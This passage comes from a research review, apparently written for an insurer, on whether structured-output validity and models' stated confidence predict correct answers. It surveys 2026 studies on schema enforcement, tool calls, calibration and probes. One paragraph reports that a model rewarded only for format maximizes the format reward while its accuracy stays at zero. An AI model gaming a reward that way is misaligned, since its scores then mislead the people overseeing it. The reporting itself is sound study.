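| GRPO | Token probability | 42.5% | 0.370 | 0.736 |
| GRPO with a separate classifier | Classifier | 42.5% | 0.363 | 0.642 |
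| CCGSPG | Token probability | 38.3% | 0.337 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | Self-report | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
| DCPO | Self-report | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 |

This test has only 30 problems, with eight solutions sampled for each, so small differences could be due to chance. Averaged over all five maths tests, accuracy was 60.4% with GRPO, 57.6% with CCGSPG, 56.5% with RLCR and 60.8% with DCPO. Training for calibration thus lowered accuracy by about three to four points when a method mixed it into the same training signal as accuracy, but caused no measurable loss when DCPO kept the two separate. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy dropped to 57.3% and its average ECE doubled from 0.128 to 0.258. Average accuracy on the programming tests was similarly close, at 51.5% for DCPO and 51.4% for GRPO.

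RLCR's loss of accuracy probably comes from the training process rather than the reward, because a perfect learner could not get a higher reward by giving up accuracy for better calibration.

DCPO's calibration reward can also make a model's stated confidence too extreme. It penalizes the absolute distance between that confidence and a target that combines the accuracy of the whole group of solutions with the score of the individual solution (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Suppose the two parts have equal weight, and the model solves a problem 70% of the time but can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.85 for right solutions and 0.35 for wrong ones. Because most of the solutions are right, the model minimizes the expected distance by stating 0.85, although its true probability of being right is 0.70. On a problem it solves 30% of the time, it does best by stating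 0.15. The reward therefore pushes confidence away from the middle while keeping it higher for easier problems than for harder ones, which would help the ranking more than the calibration. Users would still need to rescale the figures before reading 0.85 as an 85% chance of being right.

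## Experiments that test whether well-formed output is more often right

Researchers can test whether well-formed output is more accurate by asking a model for JSON, allowing it to get the format wrong, and comparing the accuracy of the valid and malformed outputs. They can also force every output to follow the schema and measure how accuracy changes. The two tests can give opposite results, even for the same model. An insurer that sends malformed outputs to staff is assuming that valid outputs are more often right, while one that turns on a vendor's schema mode may be hoping that enforcing the format improves accuracy.

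### Valid and malformed answers to the same prompt

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, ran both tests on three small open models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 computer-generated problems of five kinds: two-step sums, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds a key after some swaps, Boolean logic (using given statements to work out whether another is true) and filling in a calendar request. In one mode, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. In another, the software enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

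When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. Ray looked for the answer in malformed outputs too, so a formatting mistake didn't automatically count as a wrong answer. The published tables don't list accuracy separately for valid and malformed outputs, but a reader can derive it. They give the share of outputs that were both valid and right, and subtracting this from overall accuracy leaves the malformed outputs that had the right answer. Each family has 600 outputs, so the derived counts are:

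| Problem family | Valid outputs | Malformed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step sums | 20 of 198 right (10.1%) | 173 of 402 right (43.0%) |
| Boolean logic | 163 of 200 right (81.5%) | 58 of 400 right (14.5%) |
| Tracking the key | 174 of 592 right (29.4%) | 0 of 8 right |
| Last letters | 3 of 474 right (0.6%) | 0 of 126 right |
| Calendar request | 0 of 380 right | 0 of 220 right |
| All | 360 of 1,844 right (19.5%) | 231 of 1,156 right (20.0%) |

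Valid and malformed outputs were about equally accurate overall (bottom row). But format was a strong signal of accuracy in two of the families, in opposite directions. Malformed outputs were four times as accurate as valid ones on sums, while valid outputs were more than five times as accurate as malformed ones on Boolean logic.

Ray argues that a small model may need to write out its intermediate steps. This plausibly explains the result for sums, because an output that includes those steps before the answer is likely to break the schema. In Boolean logic, 14.5% is far below what random guessing between true and false would achieve, so many of the malformed outputs may not have contained a clear answer.

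The table also combines outputs from three models. In both sums and Boolean logic, about 200 of the 600 outputs were valid, as would happen if one model always followed the format and the other two never did. In that case, the table compares one model with two others and is little help in deciding which of a single model's outputs to trust.

Ray's results for Qwen2.5-3B, a slightly larger model, avoid that problem. The model answered 39.0% of problems correctly, and 39.0% of its outputs were both valid and right. So about 47% of its valid outputs were right, and essentially none of its malformed outputs were. Difficulty could still explain this if the malformed outputs came mostly from problems the model always fails. The relationship changes with the task and probably with the model, so an insurer can't assume that a result from one system applies to its own system.

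### Forcing every output to be valid

When Ray enforced the schema on the three small models, the share of valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, while the share that were both valid and right hardly changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

For software that uses the outputs, enforcing the format mainly made errors harder to detect. A simple format check would have rejected 1,156 of the 3,000 outputs produced without enforcement, including 925 of the 2,409 wrong ones, but none of the outputs produced with it.

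The effect differed between models. Accuracy fell by 11.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 20.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the averages imply that it rose by about 6 points for SmolLM2-1.7B, which had done poorly when the prompt only asked for JSON. Qwen2.5-3B's valid outputs had been the accurate ones when the format was not enforced, but forcing nearly all its outputs to be valid lowered its accuracy from 39.0% to 23.7%. Good format can therefore be a useful sign of a right answer even when enforcing it makes a model less accurate.

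These are artificial problems that the models mostly failed, so Ray also tested a more realistic task. Qwen2.5-1.5B read 200 requests for meetings and returned a calendar entry as JSON. All its outputs were valid whether or not the software enforced the schema, but 91.5% were correct without enforcement and 48.0% with it. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The enforced output had the right date, time, person and topic, but gave the duration as 180 minutes, which was valid because the schema required only a whole number of at least 1.

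Of the 104 enforced outputs that were wrong, 102 had only the duration wrong. These errors may come from how that model and that software handle one field, so the 43.5-point drop isn't a good estimate of how much schemas reduce accuracy in general. It does show that accuracy can fall sharply even when every output is valid.

Ray proposes letting the model solve the problem in ordinary text and then put the answer into the schema. In a smaller test with four models and 20 problems per family, this method was 40.7% accurate, compared with 36.5% for a schema with fields for reasoning and the answer, and 26.8% for a schema with only an answer field. The first two methods each produced valid output at least 97% of the time. These results favor putting "reason" before "verdict" in the insurer's JSON.

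### Is the request or the enforcement to blame?

A schema mode usually both requests a format in the prompt and enforces it in software. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effects of requesting and enforcing a format, using ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Their reasoning tests covered competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and they gave credit for correct answers even when the format was broken.

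Across the six open models, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text. Asking for a format reduced it to 57.3%, and enforcing the format as well reduced it to 55.7%. Enforcement therefore lowered accuracy slightly while raising the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Validity was also a poor guide to which model was more accurate. When the prompt only asked for a format, Qwen3-8B produced valid output 77.6% of the time and was right 55.9% of the time, while OLMo 3-7B produced valid output only 39.3% of the time but was right 64.2% of the time.

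Lee and colleagues attribute much of the loss in accuracy to models writing out less of their reasoning. In 71% of comparisons, the structured output was shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the two differed most in length. About 24% of answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. Average accuracy fell by only about four points, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right.

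Requiring structured output sometimes improved accuracy. On the logic puzzles, about 16% of OLMo 3.1-32B's free-text answers were quick guesses with no reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-text answers by filling in a table before working through the clues, while JSON led it to reason first. SmolLM3-3B improved on the science questions, but it had started below the 25% expected from guessing. But of 144 combinations of model, test, format and enforcement, 72 showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy and four showed a significant gain.

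Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and Grok and GPT-5.4-nano gained accuracy on the logic puzzles. Structured output therefore does not have to reduce accuracy. But when the software enforced XML on maths problems, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell by 59 points. Its XML was valid, but instead of calculating an answer, it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

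Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about which step causes the loss. On 200 school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.9% of the time in free text, 80.5% when the prompt asked for JSON and 55.2% when the software enforced it. Qwen3-8B improved from 90.9% in free text to 95.1% when the prompt asked for JSON, and scored 93.9% when the software enforced it. Yet Qwen3-8B lost about 9 points on Lee and colleagues' harder maths problems when the prompt asked for JSON. The two studies used different problems, prompts and schemas, and neither shows which step does more harm in general. An insurer can find out for its own model by running the same claims in all three conditions.

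Lee and colleagues also tested separating reasoning from formatting, by having each open model answer in free text and then reformat its answer in a second call. Compared with producing the structured answer directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in two. Letting the model write hidden reasoning before a single structured answer helped in 43 and hurt in 11. The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens, so it may be too slow or expensive for some uses.

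### Valid tool calls and restaurant orders

Accuracy on maths problems may fall because a schema leaves too little room for intermediate steps. Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments takes fewer steps, so it is a better test of whether making output valid also makes it correct. Verma tested this with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the expected function with the expected arguments.

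Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time even without an enforced schema, and enforcing one left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. Almost half of their valid calls were therefore wrong. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%.

By a rough calculation from those figures, about 62% of Qwen3-8B's valid calls were right without enforcement. If enforcement left those calls unchanged, only about 35% of the newly valid ones were right. Malformed calls would then have been a useful warning of errors, and enforcement would have removed that warning while leaving most of the newly valid calls wrong.

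A model can also write a valid tool call when it shouldn't call anything. When none of the available tools suited the request, Mistral-7B correctly made no call 46% of the time, compared with 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models were almost equally accurate when a call was needed.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, found an even wider gap between validity and accuracy with 300 invented restaurant orders. Four models had to return each order as JSON and reject or query any that broke the restaurant's rules. With a schema enforced, every output from every model was valid, but the share of fully correct orders ranged from 2.0% to 81.3%:

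| Model, schema enforced | Valid | Fully correct | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

The "fully correct" measure is strict, since it counts a missing default size as a failure. Wrongly accepted orders are more serious errors. Qwen3-30B accepted an order from a customer who said "No dairy for me" and asked for cheese sauce on their fries. Gemma-2-2B accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Like the burst-pipe verdict, these outputs had permitted values in every field.

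Enforcement reduced the rate of wrongly accepted orders for two of the models, from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma-2-2B. It made no clear difference to the two models whose outputs were already valid, which matches Verma's result for tool calls. Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the allergy rules before carrying it out. The insurer could similarly have a program check that a "covered" verdict doesn't conflict with an exclusion recorded in the file.

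### Training on ten solutions with wrong answers

So far the format was something a prompt or a piece of software imposed on a finished model. Fine-tuning can teach a format, and it may change accuracy as well. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten worked solutions and measured its average accuracy on five maths tests. By "format", they mean a step-by-step solution with the final answer in a box, so the word covers more here than a valid JSON object. They also tried several ways of corrupting the ten examples:

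| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8% |
| Step-by-step solutions, right answers | 64.0% |
| Step-by-step solutions, wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Steps in shuffled order | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Steps and solutions that don't match | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

Solutions with wrong answers were almost as useful as solutions with right ones, and on school maths problems, one of the five tests, they were more useful (88.2% against 84.2%). Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from imitating the format of a solution rather than from better reasoning.

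Another explanation is that the format lets the model use an ability it already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen a great deal of mathematics before the experiment, and ten examples can't have taught it much more. But a model can't get unseen problems right just by making its answers look like solutions. Writing the steps probably helps it calculate, because it predicts each step from text that includes the earlier ones. The last row of the table supports this. Training on final answers alone taught the model to skip its working, and its accuracy collapsed.

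On this reading, the layout of the examples improved accuracy by changing how the model solved problems. That fits the studies by Ray and by Lee and colleagues, where formats that cut the model's working short tended to reduce accuracy and fields that made room for it tended to help. The experiment compares whole models, not the outputs of one model, so it doesn't show that the trained model's neat outputs are more likely to be right than its untidy ones.

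Results from other models only partly test the rival reading. Training on the same ten examples with right answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six maths tests from 24.1% to 46.9%, but Mistral-7B's only from 3.7% to 3.9% and DeepSeek-Math-7B's from 9.9% to 10.2%. Perhaps the weaker models had no hidden ability for the training to bring out. However, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored exactly the same on four of the six tests before and after training, which suggests that the training barely changed the model. If it never learned the format, its result can't show how learning the format would have affected its accuracy.

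Wrong training answers can still do serious damage, as a full set of corrupted solutions did in Misra and colleagues' experiment. Ten examples may be enough to teach a layout but too few to teach many mistakes. A general model may already be able to add, but it has to learn how this insurer applies its exclusions from the handlers' decisions, so wrong decisions in the archive could do much more damage here.

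Reinforcement learning can show the same early gain from format. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a model trained on maths with a reward only for correct format. For the first 15 steps, it improved as quickly as a model rewarded for right answers, and the paper attributes about 85% of the early improvement to format. After that, the format-only model barely improved, even after 100 steps. One of the problems developers report most often in Verma's earlier handbook, *What Broke & Why*, is that the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. A model's format score can therefore rise with or without an improvement in accuracy, depending on what the model could already do.

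### Format repair mistaken for self-correction

Part of an apparent gain in accuracy may come from formatting alone. Maths tests often require the final answer in a box, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that models lose points when they put it elsewhere. If a model learns to use the box during training, its score rises even if it solves no more problems. The researchers checked whether this explained their own results, which came from rewarding a model for confidence without showing it any right answers. Rewarding confidence generally worked better than rewarding format alone, although the two were about equal on some tests. Format could therefore explain part of the gain, but usually not all of it.

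Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect in self-correction, where a model reviews its answer and may revise it. Researchers usually read a higher score after the review as a sign of better reasoning. But the score also rises if the first answer was unreadable to the marking program and the revised one is readable. The team split the change in accuracy into three parts:

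$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

For questions where both answers were readable, the content part is the number that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong. The recovered part counts questions where the first answer was unreadable and the second was right. The lost part is negative and counts questions where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable.

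Qwen3.5-9B appeared to improve by 14.5 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 0.7 points came from content. The other 13.8 came from format, as unreadable answers became readable. Across the 12 model and test pairs where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, format usually had a larger effect than content, with a median difference of 5.5 points.

An answer's content could improve at the same time as the answer became readable, so the split alone doesn't prove that the reasoning stayed the same. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text the model had written before and after the review, and forced the model to end each version with a readable letter or number. This reduced Qwen3.5-9B's apparent gain on MMLU from 14.5 points to 5.3. Across the six combinations that meet the paper's cutoff for this comparison (the text says eight), forcing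 a readable answer removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. The remainder could be real improvement, or the forced ending could itself have helped the model.

On short trivia questions, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B made small but real improvements that format repair didn't explain. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed readable answers when they reviewed them, and in five of six cases the changes did more harm than good.

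An insurer could make the same mistake when it compares its model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the base model gives 600 right verdicts on 1,000 claims and the fine-tuned model gives 750. If 120 of the 150 extra right verdicts are on claims where the base model gave no readable verdict, only 30 come from better decisions on claims both models answered. The fine-tuned model is still more useful, since staff can't act on a missing verdict, but the insurer shouldn't describe the whole 15-point gain as a better understanding of its policies.

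### Models fine-tuned for one job

Most of these experiments used general-purpose models on puzzles, maths or invented orders. Few tested a model fine-tuned for a single practical job, as the insurer's is. One very small study that did, *Pramana* (Sathish, 2026), fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 55 logic problems laid out in the six stages of a classical Indian method of reasoning. The model answered all ten new problems correctly but followed the required layout in only four, so a rule that discarded malformed outputs would have rejected six right answers.

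More often, fine-tuning fixes the format before the content. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to extract data from web pages. Training raised its rate of valid output from 83.7% to 100%. Judged against the output of a larger model, it scored 89% for choosing the right fields but only 0.46 out of 1 for the values it put in them. *VAREX* found a similar problem in small models without such training. One family returned the correct JSON structure but left many fields blank, and its 800-million-parameter model left 52% of fields blank. A fine-tuned model can also do well on both format and content. In the same test, a two-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for extraction avoided the formatting failures common at that size and got 90.8% of values exactly right.

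The most detailed evidence comes from the payments company Mastercard. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models to turn cryptic card-transaction text into ten fields, such as the merchant's name and city. They tested each model with two prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and scored the field values with F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing values and has a maximum of 1.

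Before fine-tuning, validity was a poor guide to accuracy. The best F1 score, 0.758, came from a model and prompt that produced valid output only 4% of the time, mostly because the model left out required fields. Another combination always produced valid output but scored 0.025. For six of the eight models, the prompt that gave more accurate values didn't produce valid output more often, and for four of them it did so far less often. One of the prompts didn't spell out the schema, which explains much of the difference in validity.

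After fine-tuning, every combination produced valid output at least 95.6% of the time and scored at least 0.855. Format and accuracy had improved together, but validity no longer helped much in telling good records from bad ones. With the less accurate of its two prompts, the smallest model got all ten fields exactly right in 71.5% of the 1,213 test records and made at least one error in the other 346 or so. At most 53 of its outputs were invalid, so even if all of those were also wrong, a format check would have caught no more than about 15% of the faulty records.

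## Tests of what models say about their own confidence

A format check catches few errors when nearly every output is valid, so an insurer might rely instead on the "confidence" field, such as the 0.97 in the burst-pipe output. In small models, these figures are often little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Some larger models give more useful figures, and training can improve them.

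### The case for asking

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, trace the favourable evidence back to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which found that models can express well-calibrated confidence if the prompt is suitable. A year later, Tian and colleagues' *Just Ask for Calibration* looked at models tuned with RLHF. According to Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Tian's team found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities, although it was still too high when the prompt simply asked for a number.

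A small recent test gives stronger support. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to models from two families and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. After the team corrected mistakes in the benchmark, the confidence figures had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further sampled answers had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. All the samples agreed on the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The AUROCs are imprecise because each model made fewer than ten errors. The agreement score is also coarse, with many ties, because it uses only three extra samples.

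Confidence may also affect what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Each model picked an option, then saw its answer in a separate prompt and rated its confidence in it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later it got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In all four models, the earlier rating helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token-probability confidence and question difficulty. The ratings and token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so they measured partly different things.

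Predicting abstention is different from predicting errors, and the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. Abstention also separated them poorly. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Assuming it would have kept its first answers, it had been right on roughly 60% of the questions it declined. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. An insurer with these results would send more than half its claims to staff, and the model's accuracy on the rest would be about five points higher than if it handled every claim.

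### Small models that are almost always certain

A model's stated confidence can't be used to sort its outputs by accuracy if it hardly varies. Ghosh and colleagues tested for this in an audit of five Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters, and registered their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They collected 15,000 confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, for questions ranging from obscure facts to competition maths, and 13,121 of the ratings were 90 or higher.

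Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found the same thing in another pre-registered study, with seven models from four families and 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidence figures were 95 or higher, even though most models got between 59% and 76% of the questions right. Two models never stated a figure below 50. AUROCs ran from 0.527 to 0.683, a little better than chance, and most of that signal came from the few answers with lower stated confidence.

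If an insurer's model behaved this way and the insurer paid every claim marked 0.95 or above, the insurer would pay nearly every claim the model labelled "covered", including most of those it mislabelled. Rescaling the confidence scores wouldn't help, as with Model A earlier.

Cacioli recommends screening for this before doing any calibration. The first step, which can be done without knowing the correct answers, rejects a confidence signal that has fewer than three distinct values or falls on the same side of 50% more than 95% of the time. The second rule is too strict for some uses, because a model whose figures run from 0.60 to 0.99 would fail it even if its answers at 0.99 were far more accurate than those at 0.60. An insurer could start by counting how many different figures its model produces and how often it repeats the most common one.

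The excess confidence is worst on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. All five of their small models stated figures that averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
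| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On four easier tests, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. The models' stated confidence therefore stayed high as the questions got harder, while their token probabilities fell at least partway toward the lower accuracy. An insurer that checked only routine claims, such as stolen bicycles with receipts, could find the stated confidence acceptable and miss how far it exceeds accuracy on claims with contradictory letters. These results concern how high the stated confidence is, so they don't show how well it separates right answers from wrong ones within the hard test.

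### Three ways of asking, three different answers

If a model had one stable estimate of its chance of being right, different ways of asking for that estimate should rank its answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues used three prompts. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing.

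The team had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between each pair of methods. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the passing decision, and −0.07 between the number and the passing decision. Under the third scoring rule, answering gives a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. An insurer that asks the model for a percentage and one that gives it the option "refer to handler" could therefore send quite different claims to staff, even with the same model.

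Changing the confidence prompt can change the answers. In Cacioli's trivia study, a prompt with ten confidence labels cut accuracy to below 5% in five of the seven models. The wording probably explains much of this. The system prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning, but there was no answer above, and the prompt didn't include a request for one. The problem was this prompt rather than confidence labels in general, since Kumaran and colleagues used a similar scale successfully after showing each model its own answer.

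When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a set level of confidence, Gemma almost ignored the instruction, so they tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. GPT-4o followed the instruction loosely. When told to abstain below about 46%, it abstained half the time at a token-probability confidence of 80%. A line in the insurer's prompt such as "refer any claim below 80% confidence" may therefore produce a very different cutoff.

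Stronger models may report their confidence more consistently, but it still changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words. The reported confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. At 10,000 claims a year, the wording would change how 400 to 900 claims are routed.

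A model's stated confidence and the probability it gives its answer can also diverge during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed 200 trivia questions through a dialogue with Qwen2.5-7B. Most often, in 172 cases, the probability of the model's answer rose but its stated confidence didn't. In 51 cases the stated confidence fell. Other models showed different patterns, but their two measures also disagreed. So if a handler discusses a claim with the model before asking how sure it is, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

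### Other signals on the same questions

In the experiment on distilling self-consistency, Cacioli measured several signals for Gemma 3 4B on the same 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the model's first token and 0.805 for a probe on the last layer. The model's outputs and hidden states contained much information about correctness that its stated confidence did not reflect.

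Ghosh and colleagues' comparison on shared questions, covered earlier, points the same way, since sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence. That comparison used the five-label ratings of confidence, not the 0-to-100 figures that clustered near the top of the scale.

Meyer and colleagues found the opposite, that stated confidence was much more informative than sampling agreement. The number of samples may explain part of this, since Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question and Meyer and colleagues only three extra ones. The difference in models probably matters more. Cacioli and Meyer both drew their questions from TriviaQA, but Meyer's models got more than 90% right, and their stated confidence was far more informative than that of Cacioli's small models. An insurer can't assume that self-reports are the weaker signal for every model, so it has to compare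 the two signals on its own claims.

### Results from frontier models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues' ConfidenceBench tested 15 commercial models on 200 new multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from famous books, and facts that a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model returned JSON with an answer and a probability.

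Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Its stated confidence clustered around 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

The Brier score depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence figures, but a short calculation helps to separate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, which is better, so it must have stated higher confidence, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. The paper also concludes that Gemini was the most accurate model but Opus was the best calibrated, although their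 Brier scores are equal to three decimal places.

Some of this success may come from recognizing the type of question. A model that stated 25% for the kiosk and 95% for the arithmetic would do well even if it couldn't detect a slip in its own arithmetic. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with 70.5% accuracy, and also did far worse on the unknowable questions than on the others. The benchmark scores a refusal as a random answer at 25%, which affects the scores of models that declined to quote copyrighted books.

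Within the GPT-5 family, more reasoning generally went with lower (better) scores. The low setting scored 0.141, the standard setting 0.117 and the high setting 0.121. Larger models also beat smaller ones of the same generation. But Flash-Lite scored worse than older Google models, so newer models don't necessarily give more useful confidence figures.

Frontier models can still give most of their answers very high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. In the paper's "clean" condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its average confidence in these answers was 98.5, but only 82.9% of them were right. In the "buried" condition, it gave 118 answers a confidence in that range and only five a lower one. Four of those five were wrong, so lower confidence was a useful warning, but 22 of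 the 26 wrong answers with a stated confidence were still in the 90 to 100 range. Fable 5, from Anthropic, spread its answers over more confidence levels.

Performance also depends on the task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave each conjecture a probability, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. This is respectable, since the model estimated its chances before starting work and the selection had already excluded problems it considered unlikely, but many solved problems still ranked below unsolved ones.

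*TCSAlgBench* (2026) shows that a small calibration error may mean little. On 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, an automated checker accepted about 2% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, and the model's calibration error was also about 2%, so its average stated confidence was at most about 4%. Unlike the small models, then, it does state low confidence when a task is too hard for it. But the benchmark's developers point out that the result doesn't show whether it can recognize its rare successes. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, had 18.1% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 10.8%.

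### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

A model's stated confidence may be inaccurate because the model has no information about its likely errors, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when generating the number. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They used one prompt to get only an answer from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and another to get only a confidence rating.

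The researchers had the model answer each question 50 times with different random seeds to measure how often it was right. They then trained two linear probes on the model's hidden states, one to predict this accuracy and the other to predict the model's stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and its prediction is higher the further a state lies along that direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, on new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

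The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. To check that the result held beyond a single pair of directions, the researchers also compared groups of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as between random groups.

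This suggests that the model doesn't use the accuracy signal to produce its stated confidence. The two may still be correlated in practice, even if their directions are at right angles. Height and weight, for example, are separate axes on a chart, but taller people tend to be heavier.

The accuracy signal may also simply reflect how hard a question is. Miao and Ungar's probe predicts how often a model solves a question, which is largely a measure of difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues compared probes that predicted disagreement between samples with a classifier given only the words of the question. At the layer where the probe first became useful, it failed to beat the word-based classifier in 12 of 24 cases, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. Kumaran and colleagues tested a probe for correctness in Gemma 3 27B, using the state just before the answer, and it reached an AUROC of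 only 0.59. Models may therefore contain a good deal of unused information about which questions are hard, but less about which particular answers are wrong.

Miao and Ungar also tried a prompt that asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. With this prompt, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions fell as low as −0.63, compared with a high of 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on the problem disrupts the confidence signal. However, the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the difference comes from the instruction. The insurer still has reason to compare a separate confidence request with a confidence field in the same JSON as the answer, although Meyer and colleagues got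 their good results by asking for the two together.

### What steering changed

Probes can show that a signal exists but not that it has any effect. To test for an effect, researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs, a method called activation steering.

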